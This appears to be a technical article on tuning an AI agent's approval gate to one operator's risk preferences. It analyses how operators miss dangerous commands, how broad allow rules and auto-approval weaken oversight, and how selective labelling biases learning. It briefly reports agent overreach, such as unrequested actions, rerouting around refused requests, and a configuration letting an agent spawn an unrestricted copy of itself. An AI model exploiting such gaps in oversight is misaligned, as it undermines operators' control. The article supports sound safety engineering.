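# Learning an operator's risk preferences for an AI agent from few approvals and rejections

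## How an approval gate works and why it gets so few labels

An approval gate is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and decides what happens to each action the agent proposes. It lets the action run at once, holds it until a person approves or rejects it, or blocks it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is one action, such as saving a file, deleting a branch, emailing a customer or paying an invoice. A busy agent can propose thousands of actions a week. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and whose approval counts. A deployment is one agent installed for one operator, with its own tools, data and tolerance for risk.

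Gates of some kind are now common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. They found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set the boundaries it works within, and 14 accept written policies.

Fixed rules handle most actions before any judgement is needed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a three-tier gate for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The first tier allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and anything the user has chosen to always allow. The second allows edits inside the project folder, because they can be reviewed through version control. The third sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to a classifier, a separate AI model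 that judges each action before it runs.

In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, a language model reviews any action the user's rules do not cover (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Kiro runs the action if the review finds it safe, blocks it if unsafe, and prompts the user if the review is inconclusive.

### From an action to a decision

A language model with a written policy can make these calls, but it has no small set of dials that one operator's answers could adjust. A weighted sum does. Describe each action by three features, each scaled from 0 to 1:

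- $x_1$, how irreversible it is (0 if the operator can undo it completely, 1 if nothing brings the old state back)
- $x_2$, how far it reaches outside the organisation
- $x_3$, how much money is at stake, as a share of some ceiling

The risk score adds them up, each multiplied by a weight, on top of a starting level $b$:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

The logistic function then squeezes the score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

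$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the objection probability, the chance that the operator would reject the action after looking at it carefully. Since $p/(1-p) = e^{s}$, changing a feature from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of an objection by $e^{w}$, where $w$ is the feature's weight. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a weight of 3 multiplies them by about 20.

The gate compares $p$ with two thresholds. Below the lower one the action runs, above the upper one the gate blocks it, and the range between them is the ask band, where the gate puts the action to the operator. It makes no difference whether the thresholds apply to the probability or to the score, because $s = \ln(p/(1-p))$ converts one into the other. Take invented values of $b = -7$, $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 2$ and $w_3 = 3$, with thresholds at 1% and 60% (scores of about −4.6 and 0.4):

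| Proposed action | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Score | Objection probability | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | 0, 0, 0 | −7 | 0.09% | run |
| Delete a local file that has no backup | 1, 0, 0 | −4 | 1.8% | ask |
| Email a customer and grant a small refund | 1, 1, 0.2 | −1.4 | 20% | ask |
| Pay a large sum to a new supplier | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 73% | block |

The right thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the lower threshold is too high, the gate produces false allows, which are actions that run automatically although the operator would have rejected them. If it is too low, the operator has to review too many harmless file deletions.

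The features are fairly easy to get. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive or open-world (able to interact with the outside world). *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the protocol's specification treats these marks only as hints, so a careless or hostile provider can mislabel a tool. The classifier in Claude Code targets much the same properties. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The amount of money involved can usually be read directly from the tool call's arguments.

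### Why each deployment needs its own weights and thresholds

Suppose a second operator runs a payments business whose agent pays suppliers all day. Large payments are routine there, so the weight on money is perhaps 1 instead of 3. The last action in the table, though unchanged, now scores −1. Its objection probability falls to 27%, and the gate sends it to the operator for approval instead of blocking it.

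Michael and Roesner (2026) give a non-financial example in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. A vendor might block an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for a customer who books through a small specialist travel agency and too loose for one who never wants the details sent at all, so no single version of it suits both.

The differences show up within software work too. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a system that adjusts a coding agent's autonomy to its user, and it uses two invented personas. The cautious one denies every change to programming interfaces, data models and configuration. The permissive one approves 95% of requests, so the system infers that this user wants fewer check-ins and skips the approval step for low-risk plans. At the scientific computing service in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), the need for approval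 depends on the folder. The agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without approval, but it needs approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because an unnoticed change to a configuration file could loosen the agent's own permissions. Few outsiders would have guessed this rule, which the team found by running the deployment.

Products mostly leave customers to do this tailoring by hand. All customers share a reviewer model, and each customer edits parts of its written instructions. Anthropic's classifier uses a fixed template with three slots for customers to edit: what counts as inside the organisation, which kinds of action to block (more than twenty rules by default) and which exceptions to allow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an enterprise can replace its own section of the reviewer's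 written policy, and users can write a local policy to fit their "individual risk profile", but the enterprise's version takes precedence.

Permission modes give coarser control. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code, ranging from one that asks before most edits, commands and network requests to one that runs nearly everything without asking. Users and administrators can add rules that always ask or always block. In terms of the score, choosing a mode shifts the thresholds for every kind of action together, and adding a block rule amounts to giving one feature a very large weight. An operator can't use either to make the agent somewhat more careful about refunds.

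Some research systems use numerical thresholds. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text the agent processes. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. This requires no answers from anyone, but it measures how unusual a run is, and an operator may be happy with an unusual run. *RATION* also adds up risk over a whole task, so it catches repeated actions that the score above misses. For example, restarting a service once is harmless, but restarting it over and over keeps it offline. A gate that scores each action separately would need an extra feature to catch this, such as the number of similar actions so far.

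Learning the settings from the operator's own answers is rarer than any of this. Michael and Roesner survey 21 proposed permission systems and describe one, by Wu and colleagues, that predicts a user's policy from a limited set of past permission decisions.

### How few answers there are

An approval label is an operator's explicit yes or no on a proposed action. An action without one is unlabelled, usually because it ran automatically. Unlabelled actions are far more common, and an OpenAI snapshot from April 2026 gives a rough sense of the ratio.

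*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) traces 10,000 Codex actions in an internal deployment. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The other 720 had to go outside it, and each would have interrupted a user under manual approval. A reviewer model handled them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

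So 10,000 actions produced three questions for a human. A model made the decisions in the 720 reviews under a company policy, so a learner that used them as labels would learn to predict the model's verdicts rather than the operator's preferences. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings.

Kiro's figures follow the same pattern but are less extreme. Giri and Raina report that before the automatic review was introduced, Kiro asked permission for 15.8% of tool calls in interactive command-line sessions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. That is 1,580 requests and about 46 refusals per 10,000 calls. In a later week of internal use with the review on, rules decided about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. About 2% of the actions it handled went on to the user, or about 60 requests per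 10,000 actions. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a good reviewer clearly reduces the number of labels available for tailoring it to the user.

Operators also reduce the number of labels themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose past 40% with experience. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, puts the higher figure at around 750 sessions of use. A session on full auto-approval yields no approval labels, so the people who know the agent best, and whose answers would probably be the most useful, provide the fewest labels per session. Standing rules have a similar effect, since one "don't ask again" click replaces many later answers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had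 either switched the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In August, the company began making its classifier the default in place of manual approval, with manual prompts returning only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Labels are even scarcer for rare features. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, a different population from the Claude Code users above, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, according to a model's classification. If a deployment had the same rate, 10,000 actions would include about 80 irreversible ones, and only answers about those 80 would directly show how much irreversibility bothers the operator. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had the same shortage when testing its own reviewer. Its staff got 6,122 labelled rows from about 12 hours of internal developer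 sessions after removing duplicates of common actions. They then had to generate artificial cases because the worst actions are too rare in normal work.

### A deployment with 10,000 actions a week

An invented deployment makes the arithmetic concrete. Its agent proposes 10,000 actions a week, and the current score sorts them into three bands. The objection rates below are the true ones, which the learner does not know:

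| Score band | Actions a week | True objection rate | Actions the operator would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Middle | 900 | 4% | 36 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.75% | 75 |

Blocking the whole high band would stop 30 objectionable actions and 70 acceptable ones. Asking about every action in the middle and high bands would mean 1,000 questions a week, which few people would keep answering, and an operator who read carefully would refuse 66 of the actions. If the operator answered 50 of the 1,000 questions, picked at random, about three answers would be refusals, and those three would have to inform the estimates of a starting level, three weights and two thresholds. The low band would still let through nine objectionable actions a week, and finding one of them by asking about low-band actions at random would take about 1,000 questions on average.

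Fitting the weights to the answered actions alone is supervised learning, which means looking for weights that reproduce the right answers given with the examples. Semi-supervised learning also uses examples without answers. Here, those are the thousands of unlabelled actions, which show what the agent usually does but not what the operator thinks of it.

Either way, the learner has few labels, and most are for actions the gate sent to the operator, so they provide little information about the 9,000 actions in the low band. The labels are also unreliable, because people who see prompt after prompt start approving without reading.

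## What approvals, rejections and silence tell you

Besides approvals and rejections, a gate's log records when operators edit actions before approving them, click "don't ask again", write allow rules, interrupt the agent, undo its work or do nothing. These events differ greatly in how much they reveal about the objection probability, and some are mainly evidence of something else, such as how tired the operator is of prompts.

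### What the operator wants and what is harmful

Whether the operator wants an action is separate from whether the action is harmful. An operator who tells the agent to wipe a test database wants a destructive action. An agent that rewrites a project's README unasked does no lasting damage, but the operator may well object.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separated whether the task required an action from whether the user wanted to be asked first. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach: actions beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan also asked participants beforehand whether they wanted the agent to take such actions alone, ask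 first or never take them. Someone might want the airport ride booked, as the task required, and still want to be asked before the agent spent the money.

Anthropic made a similar separation when it re-graded Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It scored the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate 0–10 scales. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was on the level of damage to a production system appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automatic classifier.

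Even whether an action is harmful depends on who is judging. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions under three personas. The cautious persona labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Personas are only a stand-in for people, but the gap is about what one would expect between two real operators.

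The risk score estimates whether the operator would object, so the ideal training label is the operator's answer after looking carefully at the action, even if an outsider would call it reckless. Harm that nobody should be able to approve by habit belongs in fixed rules outside the score. For example, Anthropic's auto mode classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

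### How often people catch a dangerous command

The best available measurement of careless approval comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

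Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These figures probably overstate how careless a real operator is, because the testers were not guarding their own code or money and had little reason to care about the test environment. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, to support a decision to switch customers to it. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw one dangerous prompt, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

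Even a much better catch rate would leave approvals weaker than they look. Suppose that 1% of real prompts are dangerous, an invented figure. Let the operator reject 13.6% of the dangerous ones, like the testers, and 3% of all prompts, which is the rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. Out of 10,000 prompts:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 286 | 300 |
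| Approved | 86 | 9,614 | 9,700 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Before the operator answers, the chance that a command is dangerous is 1%. An approval lowers it to 0.89%, and a rejection raises it to about 4.5%. A rejection multiplies the odds of danger by 4.7 and an approval multiplies them by 0.89, so it takes about 13 approvals to cancel out one rejection. This assumes the operator's mistakes are independent. If the operator misreads the same command in the same way every time, later approvals add no information.

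Another operator might also reject 3% of prompts and catch 90% of dangerous commands. An approval from this operator lowers the chance that a command is dangerous to 0.1%, and a rejection raises it to 30%. Both operators approve 97% of prompts, so you can't tell which of them is answering from the approval rate alone.

### What an approval or a rejection is about

Some approvals are careless, and others are careful but uninformed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. The researchers warn against treating repeated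 approval as a stable preference, because it can just as well come from habit, fatigue or a deadline.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't help the operator much if it shows a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. Approval of such a command is evidence only that the operator tolerates what it appears to do. If the features of the risk score come from the command's actual effects, the learner will infer that the operator tolerates effects they never saw.

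Reviewers also tend to approve more carelessly as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of a reviewer's experience to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not measure its quality directly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which suggests that they were inspecting the code less.

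Rejections are rarer and more informative, but operators often reject commands for reasons other than danger. In the table above, 286 of the 300 rejected commands were not dangerous. Some of those rejections would be slips, and many would be sensible, such as when the operator wanted a different file changed or wanted to do that step by hand. These are good labels for a gate that learns what the operator wants, but mostly noise for one that learns what is dangerous.

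Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language while the user is thinking about the task, so users evidently have objections that the prompts don't bring out. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan just to refine it. A rejected plan also covers many actions, and the log doesn't show which of them caused the rejection.

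Single rejections have a smaller version of this problem. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An ordinary reject button records "don't run this command" and "don't solve the problem this way" as the same event. If the agent then proposes five variants of a refused approach and the operator rejects each one, the log records five rejections for one objection. Two reject buttons would separate the cases, and the learner could count rejections from the same task as one.

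An edit before approval gives a more precise label. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of €80, and the operator changes it to €50 and approves. Only the amount changed, so the edit isolates the effect of money and shows that this operator prefers the smaller refund for this customer. This is slightly weaker evidence than a rejection at €80 plus an approval at €50, because the operator might have accepted €80 if editing had been more trouble. Edits that only fix wording don't change the features, so they provide no information about the weights.

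### Standing rules

An operator who clicks "don't ask again" would rather accept whatever follows than keep answering prompts. The click is partly evidence that they are unlikely to object and partly evidence that interruptions bother them. In the gate, the chance of an objection determines the weights and the starting level of the score, while how much interruptions bother the operator helps determine the lower threshold. A click after the thirtieth prompt in an hour is probably better evidence about the threshold than about the score.

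Many written allow rules are too broad to be a considered judgement on everything they cover, although they look more deliberate. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as every command that starts with `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had very broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found the same `python` rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users. One configuration file allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with all restrictions off.

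An operator who writes such a rule has not looked at the thousands of commands it covers. A cautious learner would treat the rule as approval of only the command that prompted it and leave the rest unlabelled. But a narrow rule, such as one for code formatters, can reasonably count as approval of the whole pattern. When a user switches to auto mode, Anthropic's product similarly keeps narrow rules and sets aside those that would let arbitrary code run. A rule's age also matters, because the operator may have forgotten it. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that just two of the 21 systems they examined support narrowing it again.

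When asked to set rules in advance, people mostly put off the decision. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts arrived, this group approved two thirds of the overreach actions, so choosing "ask" doesn't necessarily indicate caution. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 had a human approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

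An operator's answers can depend on the interface. Among participants who approved or denied every action individually, 40% of overreach actions ran. In the group with standing rules, 60% ran, with actions blocked by "never" rules included in the total. The actions and their descriptions were identical. Some of the gap may come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to the rules group later without random assignment. Still, labels collected before and after a prompt redesign may not mean the same thing, so the log should record which version of the prompt the operator saw. A deployment could measure the effect by copying the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which assigns 80 people to four interfaces. Two of these present the same facts in different arrangements, so a difference in approvals between those two can be attributed to the arrangement.

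### A model of the errors

A label model describes how the recorded answer depends on the answer that the operator would give after a careful look. It needs two error rates, because mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections have different causes:

- the miss rate $m$, the chance that the operator approves an action they would reject on a careful look
- the false rejection rate $f$, the chance that the operator rejects an action they would approve on a careful look

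If the objection probability is $p$, the chance that the log shows a rejection is

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, the table compares two hypothetical operators who answer questions from all three bands. One is fairly attentive and misses half of the objectionable actions. The other misses 86.4% of them, as the testers did. Both reject 1% of acceptable actions by mistake.

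| Score band | True objection rate | Recorded rejections, $m$ = 50% | Recorded rejections, $m$ = 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| High | 30% | 16% | 4.8% |

A learner that takes the inattentive operator's answers at face value estimates an objection rate that is far too low in the high band and ten times too high in the low band. The error in the low band comes from mistaken rejections, which far outnumber the real objections there even if the operator slips only 1% of the time. With a lower threshold of 1%, the gate might start asking the operator about thousands of harmless actions. The learned weights are also wrong, because the true gap between the middle and high bands is 2.3 on the scale of the risk score and the learner estimates it as 1.2.

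If the error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

For the middle band and the inattentive operator, this gives (1.5% − 1%) / 0.126, or 4%. The correction is right on average but very noisy, because dividing by 0.126 makes every sampling error eight times larger. Estimating the middle band's rate to a given precision takes about 24 times as many answers from this operator as from a perfectly careful one, and about three times as many from the operator who misses half. Getting better answers will usually take less effort than getting more of them.

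The miss rate also changes during the day. A simple version lets it depend on the number of prompts the operator has already answered in the session, $n$, and on whether the answer came too fast for the operator to have read the prompt ($h = 1$ if so, otherwise 0):

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = a_0 + a_1\,\frac{n}{50} + a_2\,h$$

The false rejection rate follows an equation of the same form with its own coefficients. This rate may well fall as $n$ grows, since someone who approves everything makes no mistaken rejections. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on and about 95% after 50 prompts. Ignoring response time, this corresponds roughly to $a_0 = 1.6$ and $a_1 = 1.4$. These starting values are pessimistic for an operator who has something to lose.

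Turan uses a different curve, in which the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of prompts and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, reliability falls to 50% after 50 prompts and to 20% after 65. Turan assumed this shape instead of fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. In a simulation with that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the gate asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. If anything like this holds for real operators, each extra question makes their later answers less reliable.

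Both curves leave out the type of action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Suppose an operator would object to 10% of deletions and 10% of outgoing emails, but notices only half of those deletions and a tenth of those emails. The logged rejection rates would be 5% and 1%. That difference would add about 1.6 to the apparent weight on deletion, entirely because the operator pays more attention to deletions.

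### Estimating the error rates

Ordinary approvals and rejections can't distinguish a careless operator from a tolerant one. Suppose operators mistakenly reject 1% of the actions they find acceptable. A recorded rejection rate of 1.5% then fits an operator who objects to 4% of actions but misses most of them as well as it fits one who objects to 0.5% and misses none. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the normal log.

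Planted test prompts are the most direct way to measure how often the operator approves actions by mistake. The gate occasionally displays an action that the operator has already ruled out, records the answer and never runs the action, as in Anthropic's study. Planted harmless actions, such as ones the operator has just explicitly requested, measure false rejections. The operator should agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will come. Twenty planted prompts are a lot to ask of one person, and they give only a rough estimate. If the operator catches 3 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 5% to 36%. A single deployment's tests therefore provide too little data to show how the miss rate changes over a session, so that estimate has to come from other deployments. Planted actions also tend to be blatant, so the real miss rate for subtle problems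 is probably higher than the tests suggest.

Repeated items need no known right answer. The gate shows the same action again in another session, without running it twice, and compares the answers. Two answers per action aren't enough, because they provide only two independent numbers (how often both answers are rejections, and how often they differ) for three unknowns: $p$, $m$ and $f$. The method needs at least three answers per action, and it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the operator hasn't changed their mind. It finds lapses of attention, but it misses consistent misunderstandings and operators who approve everything without reading, because their answers don't change between sessions.

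A better use of repeats is to have the operator review the action carefully the second time. The gate takes a small random sample of answered prompts, shows the operator each action's effects when they aren't busy, and uses the second answer as the reference. This comes close to measuring the objection probability as defined, though some disagreement would remain. In Yan's experiment, what happened to an action matched the participant's earlier stated preference only about 75% of the time in the two groups without standing rules.

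Response times are easy to collect, and a short one can reveal a careless approval, but a long one doesn't prove careful reading. A 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds to read, so an approval after one second is almost no evidence of the operator's preferences. A slow answer may mean that the operator read carefully or was away. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer, most likely because the changes waited longer in a queue. Timing should start when the prompt is on screen in an active window, and very long times should count as unknown.

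### When silence is evidence

Most actions run without a prompt and without any reaction. Silence after such an action is evidence of consent only if the operator saw it while they could still stop it. Let $v$ be the chance of that, and $c$ the chance that an operator who sees an objectionable action in time steps in. If operators never stop actions they want, silence changes the objection probability from $p$ to

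$$p' = \frac{p\,(1 - vc)}{1 - p\,vc}$$

If $p$ starts at 1%, silence from an operator who is watching closely ($v$ = 0.9, $c$ = 0.8) lowers it to 0.28%, which makes that silence stronger evidence than an approval from one of Anthropic's testers. Silence from an operator who glances at the screen now and then ($v$ = 0.05, $c$ = 0.5) lowers it only to about 0.98%, and if nobody is watching, it stays at 1%. Entering the 9,000 low-band actions as approvals would therefore be a serious mistake in most deployments, and treating them as missing data is the safer default.

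Some evidence suggests that experienced users do watch the agent. Anthropic found that people with around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) The more experienced users also approve more actions automatically, so Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from checking each step to monitoring and stepping in. Other explanations it lists are that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40% said they sometimes let one run with little active monitoring.

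A rate of 9% of turns can't give $v$ for a particular action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and may contain many actions, some of which finish before anyone could react. An operator can stop a ten-minute data migration halfway but can't stop an email once the agent has sent it. Silence is usable only if the log records whether the action was visible, whether the window was active and how long the operator had to intervene.

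Interruptions are poor substitutes for rejections. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Only some of the corrections would be objections to a particular action, and the action at fault may have come several steps before the interruption. A short follow-up question ("Was it something the agent did?") would turn some interruptions into usable labels.

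An undo identifies the action more clearly. If the operator restores a deleted file or reverses a payment, they did not want the result, although the reason may be poor work or a change of plan. Reports after the fact can be valuable because real examples are scarce. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, collected from sessions in which an employee denied an action or someone flagged it later. But operators can only undo what is reversible. If a learner counts undos as rejections and everything else as acceptable, irreversible actions will seem acceptable, and the weight on irreversibility will be too low or even negative. Undos are safe to use only for comparing reversible actions with one another.

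## Correcting for which actions were asked about

Even careful answers can mislead a learner, because the gate determines which actions the operator reviews. Suppose that in the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, the gate sends the operator only the 100 actions in the high band. The operator rejects 30 of them, so the objection rate in the log is 30%. The true rate across all the agent's actions is 0.75%, forty times lower.

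This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a microlending company that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. The company could use those records to check whether an AI system was right to be stricter than the officers, but not whether the applicants they had rejected would have repaid.

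### Missing answers and missing outcomes

With a gate, an action gets an approval label only if the operator was asked about it, and a harmful outcome can be observed only if the action ran.

| What happens to the action | Approval label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gate runs it automatically | no | visible |
| Gate asks, operator approves | yes | visible |
| Gate asks, operator rejects | yes | never happens |
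| Gate blocks it | no | never happens |

Labels for blocked actions are easy to get, because the gate can show the operator an action without running it. Finding out whether a blocked action would have done harm requires running it and risking the harm. So a deployment can collect labels for every kind of action, but there are some actions it should never run just to learn the outcome.

Without correction, this selection reinforces itself. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the feedback loop in a system where a fast predictor decides which candidate actions to execute. In the worst case, a candidate with a low score never runs, so its outcome stays unknown and its score is never corrected. An approval gate has the same problem with actions it rates as safe. If the weight on irreversibility is too low, file deletions run without the agent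 asking, the operator never labels one, and the next fit has no data that would raise the weight.

### Why a label is missing

Whether a learner can correct for missing labels depends on why they are missing. Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023), in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, use the standard classification, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976:

- Labels are **missing completely at random** if their presence has nothing to do with the action or the operator's opinion of it. A gate that picks 3% of all actions by lot and asks about those produces labels like this. They are a small fair sample, and the raw objection rate is right on average.
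- Labels are **missing at random** if their presence depends only on recorded features. For example, the gate might ask about 1% of the low band, 10% of the middle band and all of the high band. The raw rate is then wrong, but within each band the labelled actions are a fair sample of the rest.
- Labels are **missing not at random** if their presence depends on what the label would have been, even among actions with the same recorded features. This happens when the operator gets 1,000 prompts and answers only the 50 that look alarming.

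Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, point out that a randomised experiment guarantees that selection doesn't depend on the hidden answer, which can't be confirmed from data collected any other way. A gate that randomly chooses which actions to ask about and records the probabilities is running such an experiment, but only if the operator answers. If the operator lets prompts lapse, their mood determines which of the chosen actions get labels. It is better to randomly choose 50 questions that the operator will answer in full than 500 that they will answer selectively.

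In an extreme case, the operator ignores every prompt and writes in only when the agent has done something bad. Every label in the log is then an objection, so the raw objection rate is 100%. Sportisse and colleagues study a milder version, in which the chance that a case is labeled depends only on its class, as when doctors label the scans of sick patients first. They correct for this by weighting each label by one over the chance that a case of its class is labeled. An operator who only complains never labels acceptable actions, so here the correction works only for objectionable ones. If the operator complains about one in three objectionable actions, three complaints about the low band imply nine objectionable actions, or 0.1% of the band's 9,000. The one-in-three rate has to be estimated from other data, such as answers to a random sample of questions. It also has to hold for each type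 of action separately, because an operator may notice a missing file much more often than an odd email.

### Inverse probability weighting

If labels are missing at random and the query probability is known, the correction is to count each label as one over that probability. An action that the gate had a 1 in 100 chance of asking about stands for itself and 99 others like it. Let $\pi_i$ be the query probability of action $i$, let $A_i$ be 1 if the gate asked and the operator answered (otherwise 0), and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the operator would reject the action. The estimated objection rate over all $N$ actions is

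$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{A_i Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is right on average because $A_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected value of each term is $\pi_i \times Y_i/\pi_i = Y_i$, the same as if the operator had labelled every action. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the idea to a 1952 survey method by Horvitz and Thompson.

In the running example, the gate keeps asking about the whole high band and adds random checks of the other two:

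| Band | Actions | Query probability | Labels | Objections seen | Each counts as | Estimated objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 900 | 10% | 90 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| High | 100 | 100% | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | | 280 | 34 | | 70 |

Weighting gives 70 objections, or 0.70%, which is close to the true 0.75%. The raw rate among the 280 labels is 12%.

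The estimate is this close partly by luck. The low band contains nine objectionable actions, and a 1% check misses all of them in about 91% of weeks. In roughly one week in twelve, it finds exactly one. That objection counts as 100, so the estimate would be 170 instead of 70. The estimate averages 75 over many weeks, but it is somewhat too low in most weeks and occasionally far too high.

If the gate draws each action independently, the variance of the estimated number of objections is the sum of $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ over the objectionable actions. The low band contributes 9 × 99 = 891, the middle band 36 × 9 = 324 and the high band nothing. The total is 1,215, which gives a standard deviation of about 35 objections. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the nine low-band actions, out of 75 objectionable actions in all. Averaging over 12 weeks reduces the standard deviation to about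 10.

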